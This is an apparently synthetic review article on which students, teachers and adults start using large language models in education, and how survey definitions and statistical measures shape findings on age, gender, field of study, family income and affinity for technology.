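# Who starts using large language models in education, and who does not: age, gender, attitudes to technology and AI literacy as predictors

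## What counts as adoption, and how differences between groups are measured

A large language model (LLM) learns statistical relationships from documents and uses them to generate language and computer code (Padiyath, Viramontes Vargas and colleagues, 2024, *Insights from Social Shaping Theory*). The chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on LLMs. Most people in education first encountered one after November 2022, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public. Few courses required it, so students and teachers mostly decided for themselves whether to try it. Researchers have since studied who started early and who held back, and whether age, gender, attitudes to technology or knowledge of AI can predict this. Their surveys usually ask about generative AI, a wider term for AI that produces text, images or code, though respondents mostly have chatbots in mind.

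Almost all students, at least in Britain, now use AI in some way. In *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) polled 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates in December 2025 for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, and found that 95% had used AI in at least one way that academic year. The figure was 66% in the 2024 survey and 92% in the 2025 survey.

### How the question changes the answer

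Adoption means having started to use a technology, but each study has to decide what counts as starting. The 95% comes from a question that let students tick uses on a long list, whether for study, paid work, hobbies or anything else. The list included generating text with a tool such as ChatGPT, but also Google Translate and automatic captions on YouTube, so a student who had only switched on captions would count among the 95%. The 2026 list had three more entries than the year before, and a longer list can only raise the share of people who tick something.

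Only 56% ticked text generation, down from 64% in 2025, even though the share of students who use AI rose by three points. Stephenson and Armstrong call the reason for the fall unclear and suggest that students may have moved to more specialised tools. The wording probably matters too, because a student who asks a chatbot to explain a theorem may not think of that as generating text. Of these students, 61% said they had at some time used an AI assistant to explain concepts while preparing assessed work. When asked about any use of generative AI for assessed work, 94% said they had ever used it in at least one of ten or so ways, but only 12% said they had put AI-generated text directly into that work.

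How often someone must use AI to count as an adopter changes the result just as much. Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* (2026) reports that 57% of 3,801 US students surveyed in October 2025 used AI in their coursework at least weekly, and about one in five used it daily. Price (2026), in *Most College Students Use AI, Even as Institutions Lag on Clear Policies*, adds from the same survey that 13% never used it for schoolwork. The share of adopters in this sample is therefore 87% if any use counts, 57% if use must be at least weekly, and about 20% if it must be daily.

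Vague words for frequency also make comparison harder. In the *2026 Generative AI Use and Perceptions Student Survey* (2026) from St. Olaf College, a small US college, 28% of students said they had never used a generative AI tool that school year, 59% had done so rarely or sometimes, and 13% often or very often. These answers don't show how many days a week "often" means. In *Generative AI in Higher Education*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) attached a rate to each word in their survey of Middlebury College, another US college. They found that 82.7% of students used AI during one semester, with 59.0% using it at least a few times a month, 36.9% at least a few times a week, and 10.7% daily or almost daily.

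*Attention to Non-Adopters* (Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues, 2025) uses a much stricter definition. It counts people as adopters if they use chat models a few times a week or every day, and groups those who use one every couple of months with those who never do. A student who opened ChatGPT twice in a semester would be an adopter in the Middlebury study but a non-adopter in this one, so the two studies' findings about "non-adopters" are not directly comparable.

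Purpose can also serve as a threshold. In September 2026, researchers at Dartmouth (2026), a US university, surveyed a weighted national sample of 1,003 college students. Of these, 61% used AI to explain difficult concepts, 11% to find answers to problem sets, and 8% to produce text that they pasted in with little editing. These differences belong under depth of engagement, which covers how often, for how long, for how many tasks and in what way a person uses an LLM after starting. Stephenson and Armstrong's survey also asked students how they combine AI with textbooks, web pages and lecture notes. It found that 34% leaned towards the traditional sources, 37% leaned towards AI, and 29% used both equally. Nearly all of these students are adopters by the loosest definition, although they study in quite different ways.

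### Rogers's theory of diffusion

The phrase "early adopter" comes from Everett Rogers, a US scholar of communication who in 1962 drew together research on how new ideas and products spread. El Malouf and Bahemia (2023), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, review how the theory has developed since. At first only a few people adopt an innovation. Others watch them, and some follow if the innovation looks better than what it replaces. The spread becomes self-sustaining once enough people have adopted the innovation, a point called critical mass. It later slows because few potential adopters remain. Plotted over time, the cumulative share of adopters forms an S-shaped curve.

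Rogers sorted adopters only by when they started. Mahajan, Muller and Srivastava (1990) describe the calculation in *Determination of Adopter Categories by Using Innovation Diffusion Models*. It assumes that starting dates follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and divides the curve at the mean and at whole standard deviations from it. Suppose that students at a college started using an LLM on average 15 months after ChatGPT appeared, with a standard deviation of six months. The innovators, 2.5% of all adopters, are those who started before month 3, more than two standard deviations before the mean. The early adopters (13.5%) started between months 3 and 9, the early majority (34%) between months 9 and 15, and the late majority (34%) between months 15 and 21. The last 16% started after month 21, and Rogers's technical term for them is laggards.

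Mahajan and colleagues had two complaints about this. Real starting dates often do not follow a bell curve, and Rogers gave no reason why the groups should have the same size for every product. They preferred to derive the groups from a model that the marketing researcher Frank Bass had published in 1969:

f(t) = [p + q·F(t)] × [1 − F(t)]

Here F(t) is the share of eventual adopters who have started by time t, and f(t) is the rate at which new ones are starting. The second bracket is the share who have not yet started, and the first is the strength of the influence on them to start. In the first bracket, p stands for influence from outside, such as the mass media, and q for influence from people who have already adopted, an influence that grows with F. The turning points of the resulting curve mark the boundaries between groups. For the 11 household products Bass studied, q was between 9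 and 86 times as large as p. Under the formulas of Mahajan and colleagues, laggards then make up between 21% and 23% of adopters, well above Rogers's 16%.

The model also distinguishes starting early from starting independently of other people, which the everyday phrase treats as the same thing. Someone who decides independently can start at any time, even late, and someone who starts early may have been influenced by keen friends. Peer influence is easy to find among students. In the Dartmouth survey, 39% felt they had to use AI because their peers did.

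The differences a survey finds between LLM users and non-users can depend on how much of the group has already started. When 10% have started, the survey compares innovators and early adopters with everybody else. By 95%, only a few non-users are left to compare with the rest of the group. The traits that distinguish them need not be the opposite of those that distinguished the first users, so early and late surveys can correctly identify different predictors of adoption.

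Rogers's theory also predicts who will adopt an innovation first. According to El Malouf and Bahemia's review, people who learn of an innovation early tend to have more formal education and higher social status, and early adopters cope better with uncertainty and look more favourably on science and change. Rogers also argued that an innovation's spread depends on how people perceive it. Features that speed its spread include its advantage over what came before, its fit with people's values and needs, and how easy it is to try, while complexity slows it. A free chatbot that answers questions in plain English is easy to try, but whether it fits a teacher's or student's idea of honest work is much more open to dispute.

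In Rogers's account, a person first learns of an innovation, then forms an attitude to it, decides whether to adopt it, puts it to use, and afterwards looks for confirmation that the decision was sound. Without that confirmation, the person may stop using the innovation, which Rogers called discontinuance. People stop because they find something better or because the innovation disappointed them, and late adopters stop more often than early ones. Surveys differ in whether they count people who have stopped as adopters. Contractor and Reyes count the 6.0% of Middlebury students who had used AI in an earlier semester but not in the current one as non-adopters. If the measure had been whether students had ever used AI for academic purposes, these students would have counted as adopters, raising the total from 82.7% to 88.7%.

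Critics have found that the theory explains little about what happens after the decision to adopt. Padiyath and colleagues, who studied an undergraduate programming course at the University of Michigan, instead used what they call the technology appropriation model. In this model, first impressions attract or repel people before they try the tool. Those who try it test it against their needs and either build it into their routines or drop it. Those who keep it go on using it only as long as it satisfies something deeper, such as a hope about a future career. The tool may change along the way, since people often use it in ways its designers did not intend. The model suits LLMs rather well because "using ChatGPT" can mean checking a comma or having it write an essay, and a theory that covers only the decision to start using it does not distinguish between the two.

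### Access, skill and use

Internet researchers ran into the same problem two decades earlier. They had begun with the digital divide, the gap between people who were online and people who were not. In 2001 Eszter Hargittai's *Second-Level Digital Divide* argued that as more people went online, counting who was online became less useful for studying inequality. Hargittai interviewed 63 people about how they looked for things on the web, and found large differences in how long they took.

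van Dijk and Hacker divided access more finely in 2003, into four kinds that follow one another. A person needs some interest in the technology and freedom from anxiety about it ("mental access"), then a computer and a connection, then the skill to use them, and finally real occasions for use. Later, van Dijk, in *The Evolution of the Digital Divide*, claimed that inequality had moved over ten years from the earlier kinds of access to the later ones. *Digital Divide* goes further and treats access as a continuing process rather than a single decision to adopt. Current work often uses a shorter scheme with three levels, which *A Pandemic for the Good of Digital Literacy* (2025) gives as access to technology, skill in using it, and the ability to benefit from it. The same paper notes a pattern that recurs across studies of digital skills: younger, male and better-educated users show more sophisticated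 skills than older, female and less educated ones. Anyone who finds that pattern again with LLMs should therefore ask how much of it is new.

Van Dijk's scheme carries over to LLMs except in treating non-use as a lack of interest, equipment, skill or opportunity. Price reports that among US students who avoid AI for schoolwork, 74% regard its use as unethical or as cheating, and only 14% say they avoid it because they do not know how to use the tools. A student who can use a chatbot but declines on principle does not fit comfortably under any of the four headings. Rogers recognised a related fault in diffusion research, the assumption that everyone ought to adopt an innovation, and soon, which he called pro-innovation bias. Other non-users do want to adopt. Zhou and colleagues interviewed 23 US adults who rarely or never used chat models and found many who wanted to learn but had nobody to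 show them. A survey answer of "never" does not distinguish these people from those who refuse on principle.

### Percentage points, ratios and odds

Even after a study has set its threshold for adoption, the usual measures of the difference between two groups can give very different impressions of the same data. Contractor and Reyes cite Cranney and colleagues' synthesis of 76 sources, which puts adoption at 47.8% among men and 39.3% among women.

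Subtraction gives a gap of 8.5 percentage points. Out of every 1,000 men and 1,000 women, 85 more men than women use the technology.

Dividing one group's rate by the other's gives the relative gap. Men are 22% more likely than women to be users (47.8 / 39.3 = 1.22) or, equivalently, women are 18% less likely than men (39.3 / 47.8 = 0.82). Headlines may use either figure.

The odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups. The odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. For men that is 47.8 / 52.2, or 0.916, and for women 39.3 / 60.7, or 0.647. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.41, where 1 would mean no difference. Men's odds are therefore 41% higher, but their probability is only 22% higher, so readers who take 1.41 to mean "41% more likely", as they often do, are mistaken. The two measures are close only when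 the behaviour is rare in both groups. Researchers still use odds ratios because logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the effect of one trait while holding others constant, produces them directly.

The measures diverge sharply when a behaviour is very common. In an invented case where 95% of men and 90% of women use LLMs, the gap is only 5 points and men are only 6% more likely to be users. But the odds are 19 for men and 9 for women, so the odds ratio is 2.11. The ratio is high because, if the groups are of equal size, women outnumber men two to one among non-users. Gallup's figures for daily use in coursework, 27% of male students and 17% of female students, provide a third case.

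| Men and women who use AI | Gap in points | Men's rate of use ÷ women's | Women's rate of non-use ÷ men's | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47.8% and 39.3% (pooled studies) | 8.5 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.41 |
| 27% and 17% (daily use, Gallup) | 10 | 1.59 | 1.14 | 1.81 |
| 95% and 90% (invented) | 5 | 1.06 | 2.00 | 2.11 |

The invented case has the smallest gap in percentage points and the largest odds ratio. The choice of measure matters most when researchers follow a gap over time. Suppose the odds ratio stays at 1.41 while women's use rises from 39.3% to 90%. Men's use then reaches 92.7%, and the gap shrinks from 8.5 points to 2.7. One author could report that the gender gap had largely closed and another that it had not changed. The gap in points is the better guide for a university that wants to know how many students do not use the tools. The odds ratio is more informative about whether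 being a woman is still associated with not using them, though when almost everyone uses them, it depends on very few non-users. Five per cent of Stephenson and Armstrong's 1,054 students is about 53 non-users, and the odds ratio could change a good deal if a dozen of them had answered differently. The safest practice is to report both groups' rates, so that readers can calculate both measures.

### What each kind of study observes

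Most of the evidence comes from cross-sectional surveys, in which researchers question each person once and learn who reports using LLMs at that moment. To find out when people started, researchers must rely on their respondents' memories, and diffusion research has long been criticized because people misremember adoption dates. Survey results also depend heavily on who answers. Zhou and colleagues point out that 5% of US online crowdworkers had never used a chat model, at a time when 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT.

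Repeated surveys, such as the British series, ask a new sample similar questions each time. They can show that a population has changed, but not which individuals did. To see whether a given student starts or stops, researchers need a panel, in which they question the same people more than once. Usage logs, the records kept by the software, do not rely on people's memory and show how often they return. However, logs leave out anyone who never opened the tool, and often contain little about the age or gender of those who did. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign access, training or a different set of rules, so they can separate the effect of the change from the habits of people who would have sought it out anyway. Such an experiment is a poor guide to who would have started unprompted.

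## One-time surveys: age, gender, field of study and family income

### Adults in the United States and Italy

*Gender, Age, and Technology Education Influence the Adoption and Appropriation of LLMs* (Draxler, Buschek and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the earliest surveys of who had tried an LLM, conducted four months after ChatGPT's release. The 1,495 US adults surveyed were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the sample was matched to the US population by age, gender and ethnicity. Respondents read a short explanation of LLMs with a list of examples, then said whether they had ever used one. By this low threshold, 41.5% were adopters, including 49.1% of men and 34.3% of women. Adoption fell with age, from 58.2% among people aged 18 to 24 to 29.3% among those aged 65 and over.

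| Age | Women who had used an LLM | Men who had used an LLM | Gap in points | Odds ratio (from rounded rates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 50% | 66% | 16.2 | 1.9 |
| 25–34 | 44% | 62% | 18.0 | 2.1 |
| 35–44 | 30% | 58% | 27.5 | 3.2 |
| 45–54 | 35% | 47% | 12.5 | 1.6 |
| 55–64 | 26% | 35% | 8.6 | 1.5 |
| 65 and over | 28% | 31% | 2.7 | 1.2 |

Draxler and colleagues conclude that the gender gap depends on age, but their regression supports this only weakly. It compares the odds ratio between men and women in each older age group with the odds ratio at 18 to 24. The ratio is 1.49 times as large at 35 to 44 (95% interval 0.75 to 2.98) and 0.57 times as large at 65 and over (0.27 to 1.29). The intervals for all five older groups include 1, so none of these groups differs clearly from the youngest. The gap is clearly above zero in the four groups under 55 and not in the two groups aged 55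 and over, but that doesn't prove that the gaps differ. The published counts imply only about 200 respondents aged 65 and over, so the 2.7-point gap in that group has a margin of error of about 13 points.

Two years later, an Italian survey found the opposite pattern. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults between May and August 2025. Of these, 80.4% had used a chatbot in the previous 12 months, which was the study's definition of adoption. The rate was 86.5% among men and 74.7% among women, and it fell from 92% among people aged 18–34 to 61% among those aged 65 and over. Adjusted for education, income, region and experience with similar tools, the estimated gender gap was 5.0 percentage points among the youngest adults and 17.3 among the oldest.

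Much of that widening follows from the regression, which estimates one odds ratio for gender across all ages. Women's odds of adoption are 0.44 times men's, which means a gap of 6 percentage points where 95% of men use chatbots and 18 points where 75% do. Because older Italians use chatbots less, the estimated gap in points had to be wider for them. We therefore can't tell from this regression whether being a woman matters more at 70 than at 25.

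This may also explain most of the apparent reversal between the two countries. If the odds ratio is constant, the gap in percentage points is widest where about half of a group has adopted. In the United States in early 2023, the 35 to 44 group was close to that level, at 44%. In Italy in 2025, the group closest to half was the over-65s. As adoption spreads from younger to older people, the widest gap would move to older groups even if the effect of gender stayed the same. The oldest Americans fit this explanation least well, because the sample's average odds ratio would have given them a gap of about 13 points rather than 2.7. But so few of them answered that the difference could be due to chance.

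Recruitment and national conditions are other possible reasons. Older people who take paid surveys on Prolific have already overcome many of the obstacles that keep others of their age offline, and this selection may be stronger for women. Savoldi and colleagues point to conditions in Italy, including a gap in digital skills that favours men and compounds with age. They cite figures in which around 50% of Italian men but only 15% of women felt at ease with digital technologies. The two surveys differ in country, year, recruitment and definition of adoption, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of time.

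Savoldi and colleagues recruited respondents through social media, messaging apps and newspapers, and 69% were graduates, compared with about 15% of the Italian population. In a separate check, they corrected for age, gender and region but not for education, and the results changed little. They think the bias towards graduates makes their findings conservative, because divides that appear among well-educated people are probably larger elsewhere. That is plausible for education and skill but less obvious for gender, since the gap could be wider or narrower among Italians without degrees than among graduates.

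The Italian survey also asked about five older kinds of language technology: machine translation, voice assistants, writing aids such as Grammarly, speech transcription and text-to-speech. Each additional kind a person had used multiplied the odds of chatbot adoption by 1.86. Savoldi and colleagues call this the strongest positive predictor, but the ranking depends on how many kinds are compared. Being a man multiplies the odds by about 2.3, more than one additional kind does, but having used all five rather than none multiplies them by about 22. Familiarity with these tools explains little of the gender gap, because women's odds of adoption were 0.40 times men's before the researchers accounted for it and 0.44 times afterwards. It is also unclear which came first, since some people may have tried transcription or text-to-speech only after a chatbot made them curious about such tools.

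Of the 373 Italians who had not used a chatbot, 40.5% did not know that chatbots existed or did not know how to use them. The other 59.5% had no use for one or preferred not to use one. In the first group, 70% said that help with understanding and using chatbots might lead them to start. In the second group, 32% had no interest in ever starting, compared with 13% of the first group.

### Age and stage of education

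Adoption fell with age in both of these adult surveys, but among students use can rise with age. For *ChatGPT seems too good to be true*, Baek, Tate and Warschauer (2024) surveyed 1,001 US college students through Prolific in August and September 2023 and asked them to rate how often they used ChatGPT, on a seven-point scale from never to multiple times a day. Compared with students aged 18 to 23, those aged 30 to 35 scored 0.42 points higher, those aged 36 to 41 0.56 higher, and those aged 42 to 47 0.85 higher. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for gender, field, first language, type of college and the college's rules on ChatGPT.

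A group can score higher on this kind of measure because more of its members use LLMs or because its users use them more often. Draxler and colleagues measured the two separately and found that people aged 55 to 64 were less likely to have tried an LLM, but those who had tried one used it more often than users under 35. A similar pattern may explain the result for students. Baek and colleagues suggest that older students, with more academic and professional experience, feel surer that they are using ChatGPT properly, while many students fear punishment for using it. But undergraduates in their forties who answer online surveys for money may also be unusually comfortable with computers. This is plausible because Zhou and colleagues found that almost all US crowdworkers have used a chat model.

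Downey, Chen and Suter (2025), in *Factors that Influence University Students to Use (or Not Use) AI*, found no relationship between age and AI use among 280 students at a US state university in autumn 2023. This isn't surprising, because most students are close in age. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 18,000 Danish workers between November 2023 and January 2024 and found that the likelihood of using ChatGPT was one percentage point lower for each additional year of age, according to Chicago Booth's *Which Workers Are Embracing AI?*. If the same were true of undergraduates, 18-year-olds and 22-year-olds would differ by four points. A survey of 500 students of each age could easily miss that difference, because its margin of error would be about six points.

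Among school pupils, use rises with school grade. MeriTalk's *AI use for homework jumps, schools urged to clarify rules* reports that 62% of the 1,214 US students surveyed by the research organisation RAND in December 2025, from middle school to college, used AI for homework. *Students Think AI Hurts Their Thinking. They Use It Anyway* (2026) adds that students in higher grades used it more. *Understanding AI in higher education* (2025) reports that senior students used ChatGPT more often than juniors in a sample of 506 university students in the United Arab Emirates. Use therefore seems to rise through school and university and then decline with age among adults. The rise may have little to do with age itself, since older pupils get longer and more independent assignments and probably have freer access to devices.

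To separate age from stage of education, researchers would have to compare students of different ages in the same year of the same course. Baek and colleagues come closest, because their sample includes undergraduates of many ages. But they did not adjust for year of study, so some of the heavier use among older students could be due to their being nearer to graduation.

Among adults, too, part of the apparent effect of age may be an effect of education. Draxler and colleagues found that the odds of having used an LLM were 0.43 times as high for women aged 65 or over as for women aged 18 to 24. In a second model, which covered only college graduates and accounted for technology degrees, the ratio was 0.71, with an interval that included no difference. Savoldi and colleagues found that, after adjusting for age, the odds of adoption were 1.63 times as high for graduates as for non-graduates.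 Among the students Baek and colleagues surveyed, those at four-year institutions scored half a point higher than those at community and technical colleges.

Estimates of how many school pupils use chatbots depend on how the question is worded, as they do for students. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents in autumn 2025. Of the teenagers, 54% had used a chatbot for schoolwork, according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026). Of all the teenagers, 44% did "some" or "a little" of their schoolwork with AI, which leaves about 10% who did most or all of it that way. eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026) reports that 71% of students in RAND's survey had used at least one type of AI tool for school, but only 60% had used a chatbot. By October 2026, four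 in five teenagers were using chatbots, according to Chatterjee's *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (2026), though that figure covers emotional support as well as schoolwork.

Larger student surveys have also found differences between groups. *Perceptions and usage of AI chatbots among students in higher education* (Stöhr, Ou and Malmström, 2024) analysed answers from 5,894 students across Swedish universities. The survey's first results appeared a year earlier in *Chatbots and other AI for learning* (Malmström, Stöhr and Ou, 2023). Use of ChatGPT was already widespread, but few students used other chatbots. Answers differed significantly by gender, academic level and field of study. In a sample of that size, though, two groups of equal size need to differ by only about 2.6 percentage points to pass the usual significance test. A significant difference is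 probably real, but a university planning its support would also need to know how big it is.

Ravšelj, Keržič and colleagues (2025), in *Higher education students' perceptions of ChatGPT*, studied early reactions around the world. A pooled international sample can show a gender gap that doesn't exist within any country. Suppose that 80% of students use ChatGPT in one country and 30% in another, with no gender gap in either. If 600 men and 400 women answer in the first country, and 400 men and 600 women in the second, the pooled rates are 60% for men and 50% for women. The ten-point gap arises only because a larger share of the men answered in the country where more students use ChatGPT. Comparing men and women within each country avoids the problem.

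### Field of study and occupation

Men are more likely than women to study technology, and people who study technology are more likely to use LLMs, so field of study may explain part of the gender gap. Draxler and colleagues examined this among the 836 college graduates in their sample. Among technology graduates, 66.3% of men and 66.2% of women had used an LLM. Among other graduates, 44.4% of men and 28.4% of women had. The researchers conclude that education in technology eliminates the gender gap, and they recommend more such education.

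The recommendation goes further than the evidence. Judging by the counts, the sample contained only about 71 women with technology degrees, so their true rate could easily have been ten percentage points higher or lower. In the regression, the odds ratio between men and women is an estimated 0.60 times as large among technology graduates as among others, but the interval runs from 0.32 to 1.13, so the gap could be equal in both groups. Women who choose a technology degree may already have been keener on new technology than other women, in which case teaching the subject to everyone else might not have the same effect.

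The same figures suggest that field of study accounts for roughly a quarter to a half of the gender gap in this sample, depending on the method of calculation. The rest comes from differences between men and women in the same field. Working back from the numbers of users, about 40% of the male graduates and 17% of the female graduates had studied technology. Overall, about 53% of the men and 35% of the women had used an LLM, a gap of 18 points. If women had studied technology as often as men but kept their own rate of use within each field, their overall rate would have been about 44%, closing 9 of the 18 points. If men had instead studied technology as rarely as women, their overall rate would have been about 48%, closing 5 points.

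Baek and colleagues also found a gender difference after adjusting for whether students were studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). Women scored 0.63 points lower than men on general use of ChatGPT, 0.32 lower on use for writing and 0.37 lower on use for programming. STEM students scored 0.47 points higher than others on general use. However, the STEM category groups computer science with subjects such as physics, so field could still explain some of the gender difference if women in STEM were less likely to study computer science.

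In this survey, students who said their college banned ChatGPT scored 1.36 points lower than students who said theirs allowed it, more than twice the difference between men and women. Only 7% said their college allowed it, 29% said it did not, and 44% were unsure. The students reported these rules themselves, and heavy users may have been more inclined to believe they had permission.

The Danish survey is the most demanding test, because Humlum and Vestergaard could link its answers to government records of jobs, earnings and education. They chose 11 occupations that AI was likely to affect, including teaching, office work, journalism and software development. About half of the workers had tried ChatGPT, from 34% of financial advisers to 79% of software developers. Women were 20 percentage points less likely than men to use it, even among people in the same occupation and workplace who did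 a similar mix of tasks, so differences in the kind of work people do can't explain this gap.

Humlum and Vestergaard also asked about obstacles to using ChatGPT. Women who met an obstacle most often mentioned a lack of training, while men were more likely than women to mention their employer's restrictions or worries about confidential data. But when the researchers offered information on how to use ChatGPT at work, men were more likely to sign up for it. This suggests that lack of training probably doesn't explain the whole gap, and that voluntary courses could attract mainly people who are already interested.

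These results are only a rough guide to teachers, because the estimates for age and gender pool all 11 occupations. If teachers followed the general slope of one point per year, a 55-year-old would have been 30 points less likely than a 25-year-old to use ChatGPT in the winter of 2023–24. A gap that large is unlikely to have lasted everywhere. Morning Consult's *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (2026), a survey that IBM commissioned, found that 84% of 1,019 US school educators had experience with AI tools in July 2026. The sample included school leaders and specialists as well as 626 classroom teachers. With an average that high, a slope of one point per year across a whole career would put the youngest educators above 100%. Age may still influence how often teachers use the tools, or what they use them for.

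Field also affects which tasks people do with an LLM. *Gender and functional differentiation in generative AI usage among Malaysian higher education* (2026) surveyed 443 students between October 2024 and February 2025 and sorted them into four groups by the tasks for which they used ChatGPT. One group (32% of the sample) used it mainly for coding, and another (33%) mainly for text. Men were concentrated in the coding group. A survey about programming alone would therefore find a larger gender gap than one about essays, even if equal numbers of men and women had started using LLMs.

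Whether researchers should adjust for field of study depends on their question. An adjusted gender gap shows whether men and women on the same course differ, but not how many women across a whole university are non-users. If the same expectations put women off both technology courses and chatbots, then gender affects adoption partly through field, and adjusting for field removes that part of the effect.

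### Samples in which women use AI more

Not every survey finds that men use AI more. The clearest exception is the survey by Downey and colleagues, in which women used AI much more often than men. Women averaged 3.63 and men 2.56 on a seven-point frequency scale, where 2 meant about once a month or less and 4 meant about once a week. Women also spent more time with the tools each week. Overall, 38% of the students never used AI.

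The sample was small and probably unusual, however. Downey and colleagues emailed about 9,000 students and received 523 replies, of which 243 were too incomplete to use. The remaining 280 came from about 3% of the students contacted, including 163 men and 91 women. If women who liked AI were especially willing to finish a long questionnaire about it, the survey would have overstated how much women at the university used it. The women who answered did like AI more than the men did, and they also found it more useful, trusted it more and felt less anxious about it.

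Once Downey and colleagues took those attitudes into account, gender no longer predicted use. Men and women did differ in how much they used AI, but that difference went along with a difference in attitudes, and a man and a woman with the same opinion of AI used it about equally often. The same could be true in samples where men use AI more.

Women also reported more use than men among the 506 students in *Understanding AI in higher education*, the study from the United Arab Emirates. The Arkansas researchers' survey was done in a different country and at a different time, so the same accident of sampling is less likely to explain both results. Savoldi and colleagues cite a Norwegian study with the more usual result, *Gender Differences in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, in which women at university used chatbots less often than men. The women also expressed a stronger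 need to learn how to use them appropriately.

The evidence suggests that men use large language models more than women in most places, since this gap appears in the larger samples and in the Danish comparison within workplaces. But the gap reverses on some campuses, which counts against a fixed difference between men and women. This variation is easier to explain if the gap depends on what people in a given place study and whether they regard AI as useful and legitimate.

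### Family income

Family income may affect who starts using chatbots, even though basic versions are free. In the Italian survey, people who placed themselves in a higher socioeconomic bracket had 1.71 times the odds of adoption of those in a lower one, after adjustment for education. In Baek and colleagues' survey of US students, only those in the lowest income group, with family incomes of up to $50,000, raised worries about the cost of ChatGPT and the limits of its older version. Students with higher family incomes were also generally less negative about ChatGPT in their comments.

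For teenagers, part of the difference may come from their parents. In RAND's nationally representative surveys of about 1,000 US parents and 1,800 young people aged 12 to 18, parents with higher incomes used AI more than other parents and encouraged their children to use it more (Diliberti, 2026, *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More*). Prothero (2026) writes in *Do Parents Encourage Kids to Use AI for Schoolwork?* that teenagers seem to take in what their parents tell them about AI.

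RAND concludes that parents' habits and encouragement contribute to an income gap in the use of AI for school. That is reasonable, but a one-time survey can't establish it. Richer families also tend to live near better-funded schools, which may be more willing to let pupils use AI. Some parents may also encourage AI use because their children already use it well.

CRPE's *AI is moving fast but school responses and parent opinions are not* reports an earlier survey of parents, in which over 40% of those in the highest income group said their teenagers had used AI for school, compared with 19% in the lowest. These figures give only a rough idea of the income gap, because parents do not always know whether their teenagers use AI. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of parents said their teenager used chatbots, while a higher share of teenagers said they used them. Parents who rarely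 use AI tend to have lower incomes. If they are also less likely to notice when their children use it, surveys of parents will exaggerate the income gap.

In a Pew Research Center survey, one in five teenagers from households with incomes below $30,000 said they did all or most of their schoolwork with the help of chatbots. The share was similar for incomes between $30,000 and $75,000, but only 7% in households with higher incomes. This is consistent with RAND's finding, because richer teenagers may be more likely to use AI at all while poorer users rely on it for more of their work. The income groups could therefore rank in the opposite order depending on whether a survey counts all users or only heavy ones.

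Wonkhe's *Disadvantage is a predictor of AI use* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 1,055 students at 52 British universities and colleges, those eligible for means-tested funding were nine percentage points less likely than others to use AI on assessed work. If a third of the sample was eligible, the margin of error would be about six points, so the difference is probably real but its size is uncertain. The gap may reflect reluctance, as these students did not seem to feel left behind. Only 45% of them thought that not using AI put them at a disadvantage, against 62% of other students, and more of them said that the line between acceptable and unacceptable use was completely clear to them (38% against 28%).

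In the Wonkhe article, Jim Dickinson offers two explanations. Poorer students may be cautious because an accusation of misconduct would have worse consequences for them, particularly if they could not afford to repeat a year. Or they may care less about AI and prefer to finish their degrees in their own way. He thinks the second explanation fits their written comments better. Clearer rules might reassure students who are afraid of punishment, but they would make little difference to students who don't want to use AI.

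Eligibility for funding is only one measure of disadvantage, and others give different results. Students who were the first in their family to go to university were 11 percentage points more likely than others to find the rules unclear, whereas students eligible for funding found them clearer than their peers did. Among eligible students, 17% used AI to understand concepts or materials, compared with 32% of the rest. Eligible students who used AI mostly used it to plan, structure and produce their work.

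## Surveys of attitudes: affinity for technology, worry about risk, and acceptance models

Students of the same age and gender, on the same course, can still differ over whether to try a chatbot. Attitudes may explain that difference, as well as some of the differences between groups. In the survey by Downey and colleagues, for example, gender no longer predicted AI use once the researchers accounted for what students thought of AI. Some researchers ask how much people enjoy technology in general. Others ask what worries people about AI, or how useful and easy to use they find ChatGPT.

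### The ATI scale

Franke, Attig and Wessel (2018), in *A Personal Resource for Technology Interaction*, define affinity for technology interaction (ATI) as "the tendency to actively engage in intensive technology interaction". They trace this trait to need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking hard. Someone high in ATI might explore every menu of a new phone, while someone low in it might learn only the few functions they need.

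The affinity for technology interaction (ATI) scale has nine statements, which people rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree). Six express interest in technical systems, such as liking to test the functions of a new one or trying to understand exactly how it works. Three express indifference, such as dealing with technical systems mainly out of necessity. Researchers reverse the ratings of these three, so that a 2 becomes a 5, and average all nine, so a higher score means greater affinity. In *A multi-method psychometric assessment of the affinity for technology interaction (ATI) scale*, Lezhnina and Kismihók (2020) reanalysed answers from 240 people and found that the statements measure a single trait, with a reliability of 0.90 (1 would mean no random error).

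The scale also has a four-statement short form. Wessel, Attig and Franke explain in *ATI-S* that people who volunteer for technology studies probably enjoy technology more than the public does, and that a quick measure lets researchers check for this. An online survey about LLMs is likely to have the same bias.

ATI does not measure skill. In the studies by Franke and colleagues, people with higher scores reported more success in solving technical problems, but none of the nine statements tests whether they can solve one. The scale also does not mention AI. A keen programmer might score 6 and refuse to use chatbots on principle, while a student who wants to finish an essay with minimal effort might score 2 and use ChatGPT every day. Using a chatbot only requires typing a question, so it probably takes less affinity for technology than using most earlier software did. If so, ATI should predict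 who experiments with an LLM better than it predicts who merely uses one.

### A German survey of everyday learning

*Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning* (Terzimehić, Bühler and Kasneci, 2025) contains the most detailed test of ATI. It surveyed 776 adults in Germany through Prolific in February 2025 about learning in everyday life, including hobbies, practical skills, work and university study. Of these, 678 (87%) had learned with an LLM or similar tool, 83 had used one but not for learning, and only 15 had never used one.

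| | Never used an LLM (15 people) | Used one, but not to learn (83) | Learned with one (678) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 35.0 | 34.9 | 31.1 |
| Share who are women | 67% | 64% | 46% |
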